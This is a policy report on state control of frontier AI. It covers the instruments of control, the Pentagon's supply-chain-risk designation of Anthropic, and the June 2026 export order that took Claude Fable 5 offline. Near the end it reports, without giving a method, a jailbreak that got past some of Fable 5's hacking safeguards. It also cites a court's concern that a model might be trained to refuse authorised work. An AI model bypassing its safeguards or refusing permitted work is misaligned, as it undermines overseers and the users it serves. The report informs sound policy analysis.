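# Governance of frontier AI development under differing degrees of state control

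## What it means for a state to control frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the Claude models from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI, two American companies. These models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In its account of the federal review of AI models, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a definition under which a frontier model must "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that qualifies this year may therefore not qualify next year, and regulators have to keep updating any rule that uses the term.

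Private firms train nearly all frontier AI models, which is unusual for a technology of such strategic importance. The United States built nuclear weapons inside a government programme from the start, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that no private actor has authority to develop them. With AI, the state became involved later and has to work through firms that already hold the technology. According to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a small number of companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In what follows, state control means the ability of public authorities to direct, set conditions on or stop the training or deployment of a model, whoever owns the developer (the organisation that trains it).

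### From training to release

Training produces a model, and deployment makes it available to users. Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, a developer uses thousands of chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data until the model becomes good at predicting what comes next. This produces the model weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights using specialised data and repeated practice on tasks, so that the model follows instructions and writes working code.

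OpenAI and Anthropic are shifting their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) from pre-training to post-training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the two companies' combined compute in early 2024 and will take a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. This shift makes it harder to regulate AI by requiring developers to notify the government before "a training run". Such a rule assumes one large, identifiable event, and a developer that keeps improving a model through post-training may not produce one.

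Next the developer tests the model, often uses it internally, and decides how to release it. It can restrict the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on servers it controls. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". This choice limits what a government can do later, because a developer can switch off a hosted model overnight, but published weights can spread around the world within hours and nobody can recall them.

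### Inputs a government can reach

Governments have tried harder to control chips than any other input to AI development. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. The US government can therefore hurt a foreign developer by refusing to sell it chips. Smuggling limits the effect, though. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

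Officials can deal with a small number of firms that run data centres and cloud services. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government can require such firms to report to it or restrict whom they serve. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, postponed releases because it lacked chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that its developers lack advanced chips and memory.

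A state can influence AI developers through their staff, using visas, security clearances and rules on what foreigners may see. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. A state can also influence developers through funding. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer with costs this high needs outside money, and a government can supply some of it or vet the other investors.

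Of all the inputs, model weights have the least history of state control. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Chesterman, the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips.

### Where the developers are

At the end of 2026, the AI frontier in the strict sense is in the United States, and its closest followers are in China. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index, and every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Later evidence points to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the Artificial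 Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between them. The same article puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months, a figure that deserves some caution because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores.

The United States and China also differ in how many developers they have. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. An official in Washington can bargain with three firms one at a time, which is hardly possible with dozens.

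Other countries host much less. Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom because the developer has British roots and an American owner. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.88 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the same week scored 142.55. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia pursue what *Sovereign AI* (2025) calls state-led models of AI sovereignty. Most governments have no frontier developer to control and must depend on foreign ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, that a foreign government can now revoke that access, and that all but a handful of states can build only a partial substitute.

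### Ownership and authority

State control of frontier AI depends on authority, the power to decide what happens to the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* breaks authority into custody, release authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available), access controls and ultimate decision rights. Ownership of the developer brings profits and, usually, the right to appoint the board, but it is a poor measure of control because a state could hold every share and let the managers train and release whatever they liked.

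The reverse case occurred on 12 June 2026, when the US government, which owned no part of Anthropic, ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts that the company could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

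Control over inputs can have a similar effect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a scenario in which a government monopolises the necessary compute, which in practice bans frontier training outside its own project without nationalising any company. China already has many tools short of ownership. The Cairo Review lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, procurement and compute allocation, and argues that these tools give Beijing less need to seize a developer.

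Governments also have good reasons to prefer authority without ownership. Taking over a developer in the United States would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly. In either country, a takeover could drive away the researchers who made the developer valuable. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that states have sought control over the strategic uses of other militarily valuable technologies without owning the underlying science. Ownership would still give a state somewhat more control, because an owner can replace managers who resist, while an outside authority has to keep pressing them.

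### Instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | How it works | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer lets officials examine a model before release | Everything, including whether to take part |
| Disclosure duties | The law obliges the developer to publish safety plans or report incidents | What to train and when to release it |
| Procurement terms | The government buys only on conditions that it sets | Whether the contract is worth the conditions |
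| Licences | The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | Whatever the licence permits |
| Export controls | The government forbids the supply of chips, weights or access to foreign countries or persons | Training, and supply to domestic users |
| Compulsory orders | The government uses emergency or defence powers to demand information, priority service or a halt | Whatever the order leaves alone |
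| Part ownership | The state buys shares and may gain votes or a board seat | Daily management, subject to those votes |
| Full ownership | The state holds the whole developer and appoints its managers | Whatever the state delegates |

The ranking follows legal form, but in practice a measure can be milder or more severe than its rank suggests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, only to make developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. An export control should not affect domestic users, yet the June 2026 control cut off access to two models for Americans as well as foreigners.

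Voluntary arrangements, the weakest instrument, can also become mandatory. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to new models. Fried describes this as a requirement, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) finds no licensing or preclearance duty in the order. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, reports that the drafters cut the access window from 90 days to 30 and kept a disclaimer meant to address concerns that voluntary review would become licensing.

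The export order against Anthropic came ten days after the signing. The Center for American Progress argues that the order turned the "voluntary" framework into de facto licensing. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The licensing argument is persuasive about incentives, since a developer that has watched officials pull a competitor's product will think hard before declining a request. It is weaker about law, because a licence normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal, and a developer under informal pressure may have neither.

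Governments have rarely used the stronger forms of control. The United States has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. The Cairo Review predicts that government control will grow gradually while developers stay in private hands. It calls this soft nationalisation and describes outright seizure as an option for a crisis.

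Most American activity so far concerns the release of models, but policy instruments can also apply earlier in development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules that depend on how much compute a developer uses, starting with risk assessments before frontier training runs and later adding security requirements, usage reports and audits of data centres.

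### Central, private and societal control

The central state, private actors and wider society can each hold some control over frontier AI. Central state control belongs to the national executive, meaning the president or cabinet, the ministries and the security agencies. Private control belongs to developers, their boards and investors, and their suppliers. Societal control is the constraint that courts, legislatures, employees, civil society, the press and voters impose. Here it also includes governments below the national level, which can act against the central government's wishes.

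American disclosure rules show why the third category is necessary. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A year later, a California law took effect that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new requirements, New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The White House gave up some of its control over developers, but they did not gain all of that freedom because state legislatures imposed duties of their own.

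Voters can push the same way. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and in an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI developers and the White House's ties to industry, but the federal bills that would require audits or evaluations have not become law.

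### Five questions for every case

Countries' laws differ too much for a single scale of control to be very useful, but the countries can still be compared using five questions.

1. **Who owns the developer?** The answer settles who can replace the managers, and whether the state has to work from outside.

2. **Who sees a model before release?** Under the June 2026 order, Just Security notes, the National Security Agency can designate covered models by a secret procedure, and a few "trusted partners" may then enjoy privileged access indefinitely. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

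3. **Who can stop a training run?** Often only the developer can, or a cloud provider on whose chips the run depends. Controls on chip sales can prevent a future run, but they do little about one already under way.

4. **Who can stop or condition a release?** The Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 episode has cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a procedure as they went. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the suspected weakness in the model, which gave a supplier a part in the decision.

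5. **Who can challenge that decision?** A right of appeal is worth little if the appeal takes months and the model is already offline. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, the company went to court and received conflicting rulings. Over Fable 5 it complied first and objected in public. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and to early government access to its future models.

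## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Governments can influence AI developers through procurement. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last restrictions on military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the government barred it from defence work and tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with it. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether that response was legal.

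### Anthropic's classified work

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute began. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a history that both sides largely accept. Intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, in March 2025. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

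Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave commercial customers, letting the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once it had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

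### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that permitted "all lawful uses" in place of Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law could not resolve this concern, because he was objecting to the limits of the law itself.

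On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

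The court record makes it possible to date what followed quite closely:

- **26 February:** Amodei announced publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access that the Pentagon wanted.
- **27 February:** At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.
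- **2 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received formal notice. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

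Hegseth had therefore announced the result before anyone at the Pentagon had written the analysis that was supposed to justify it.

### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts without the usual procedures for suspending a contractor. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each relying on a different statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

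Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that global technology supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Pentagon instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains that this statute has a wider reach because it covers "any person" who might interfere with the technology.

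Either designation also affects firms that sell to the Pentagon. Under § 3252, a contractor building a military intelligence system may have to remove Claude from it, but could lawfully keep using Claude for unrelated commercial work. Hegseth's post made no such distinction and forbade all commerce with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported this ban, but never withdrew it.

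Before any court had ruled, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract also switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that § 3252 does not cover. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

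### The two lawsuits

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Judge Lin in San Francisco heard the § 3252 case, and on 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation. In her view, the government's stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon could still replace Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the court in Washington had ruled on the other designation.

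The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the panel acknowledged the case raised "novel and difficult questions". Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts despite having won its injunction.

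On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that § 3252 addresses covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations require. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

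The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that § 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

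The difference in statutes explains much of the conflict, and the Washington majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions. The courts also stressed different facts. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot access or change a model after delivery. The Washington majority looked at what Anthropic builds in beforehand, since a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks and it will still refuse them after delivery. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, but the rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile because both courts judged the same conduct by the same officials in the same week.

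Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. In its petition, it argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, with the full court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He bases this on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

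Going into December 2026, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the Pentagon.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government's central argument is about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over a software supplier. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. For example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts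 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin underrated the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That offer suggests Anthropic was not claiming much of a veto, but it does less to address the practical worry about depending on a supplier whose terms the government rejects. The government allowed itself six months to remove Claude, which is a long time to remain dependent during a conflict.

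Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse a contract term without being punished for it. Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon can choose its vendors. It could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, points out. The government answered that ordinary measures would not address Claude reaching the Pentagon through subcontractors. Lin was unconvinced, because Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. Those rules apply only when a firm has withdrawn voluntarily or the government has moved to suspend or debar it, so the government's point has some merit, but it cannot justify a ban on unrelated commerce.

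Whether the designation was punishment depends on motive, and the evidence is mixed. Michael's memorandum strongly supports Anthropic's case, since it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's case because it tied the threat to one contract term, which suggests that he wanted Anthropic to accept the term more than he wanted to silence the company. The D.C. Circuit majority took roughly that view and, according to PJ Media, attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of terms. Lin thought the timing counted against that view, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had raised no supply-chain concern until the argument became public.

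### Competing suppliers

Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because he had alternatives. At the February meeting he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. On 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

In a memo to his staff that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the terms. He was describing a rival's contract on the day Anthropic lost its own, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. The term "safety layer" suggests a technical safeguard around the model, which would differ from Anthropic's contractual bans. Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in OpenAI's contract and in any contract that Google or another developer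 signs.

Some employees of the competing developers did not welcome the opening. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and several technology trade associations also filed in support. The associations' members sell to the government themselves and feared similar treatment.

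### The reach of purchasing power

The Pentagon's direct spending gave it little leverage over Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the pressure came through other firms. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon will drop a supplier rather than risk its own contracts, even when the legal threat is doubtful. Courts work too slowly to prevent the first round of losses. Lin's injunction was quick for a court, but it still came 27 days after Hegseth's post.

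Neither designation gave the government power over what Anthropic trained or whom else it served. On 7 April, with the Washington case still undecided, the company announced a restricted release of Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials on the model, and news outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. When the government moved against a model's release in June, it needed a different legal power, export control. The Defense Production Act might have given the government more control over Anthropic's decisions, but Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it.

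Procurement can still affect training indirectly. Developers already adapt models to win government work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 strengthens that incentive. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and if the reading survives, the Pentagon could cite those refusals as grounds for excluding any of those developers. A developer that wants defence contracts will then have good reason to train a version that refuses less.

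## The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Procurement gave the Pentagon no control over who else could use Anthropic's models. Between April and June 2026, other parts of the US government gained some control over access, first by asking Anthropic to restrict one model and later by ordering it to cut off two others. The order, based on export-control law, took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

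### Mythos Preview and an informal request

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's hacking abilities too powerful for the public. According to News Anyway, it gave selected companies access through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first.

Anthropic made this choice itself, but The Cairo Review argues that it thereby conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. One could also read the episode as evidence that a developer can restrain itself, though the next developer may have weaker reasons to do so.

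The White House then asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, gives two apparent reasons. Officials worried that the model's capabilities would reach the wrong hands, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both more customers and the government. The second concern shows the government acting as a large customer protecting its own supply, as well as protecting the public. The White House was also reportedly preparing guidance to help agencies adopt Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

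No law specifically authorized the White House to block a model's release, and the White House had set no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

### The June executive order

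President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the order Trump signed on 2 June, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two "nearly identical". The early-access window was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30, which could fit either description.

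The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the National Security Agency's director designate "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would use the model next.

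In the text, the 30 days end at the planned release to "other trusted partners", so officials could see a model more than 30 days before the public does. Several news reports instead described this as access up to 30 days before public release.

Trump explicitly rejected compulsion, and nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But developers gained few protections. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, points out that officials will share test results only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding, and that developers have little scope to contest a finding when the record is secret.

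The rejection of licensing limits only what officials may build under that one section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law. These include the Commerce Department's power to require export licences, which it soon used against Anthropic.

### From launch to return

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse, including for hacking, and Mythos 5 runs with some of them lifted.
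- **10 June:** A well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, after a day of phone calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, though its other models stayed online.
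- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- **26 June:** Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users.
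- **1 July:** Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations.

### A foreign engineer in San Francisco

The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, anyone in the United States who releases controlled technology to a foreign person is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

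Suppose a Canadian engineer works for a software company in San Francisco on a temporary visa. On 11 June she could use Fable 5 like anyone else in her office. From the evening of 12 June, the government treated her use as an export to Canada, for which Anthropic needed a licence. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies such as Canada. A colleague with a green card could lawfully have kept using the model.

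Anthropic had no quick way to tell the two of them apart. Both might use an account in their employer's name, which shows who pays for the service but not the citizenship of the person using it. Blocking users by location would not have worked either, since the engineer is in California. It would also have cut off Americans travelling abroad, whom the order did not cover.

Her employer could have told her to stop logging in, but that might not have been enough. Many companies build models into their software, so a programming tool could send her work to Fable 5 without her choosing the model or knowing about it. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for such indirect use by foreign staff and contractors.

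Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). To keep serving Americans without risking a violation, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of everyone using each account, starting on a Friday evening. Switching both models off was the only reliable way to comply immediately.

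The order would have kept the engineer away from the model even if she worked for Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

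The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person in the world.

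It is also doubtful whether the engineer in San Francisco receives any technology. When she sends a prompt, the model weights stay on the server and she gets back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

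Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology gradually. Through distillation, users can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Showing a foreigner a running program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the running version.

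Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack tool, might qualify. But this argument supports controls only on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep such answers from users, which was in dispute.

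Legion LegalTech's lawsuit brought a new question of export law before a court in Washington. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little time for a judge to rule.

### The disputed weakness

Both sides accept that testers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking-related work. They disagree about how much it unlocked and how Anthropic reacted.

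Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. It did raise the possibility that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Sacks said publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround unlocked the more powerful version's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

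Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would defeat them across a wide range of tasks.

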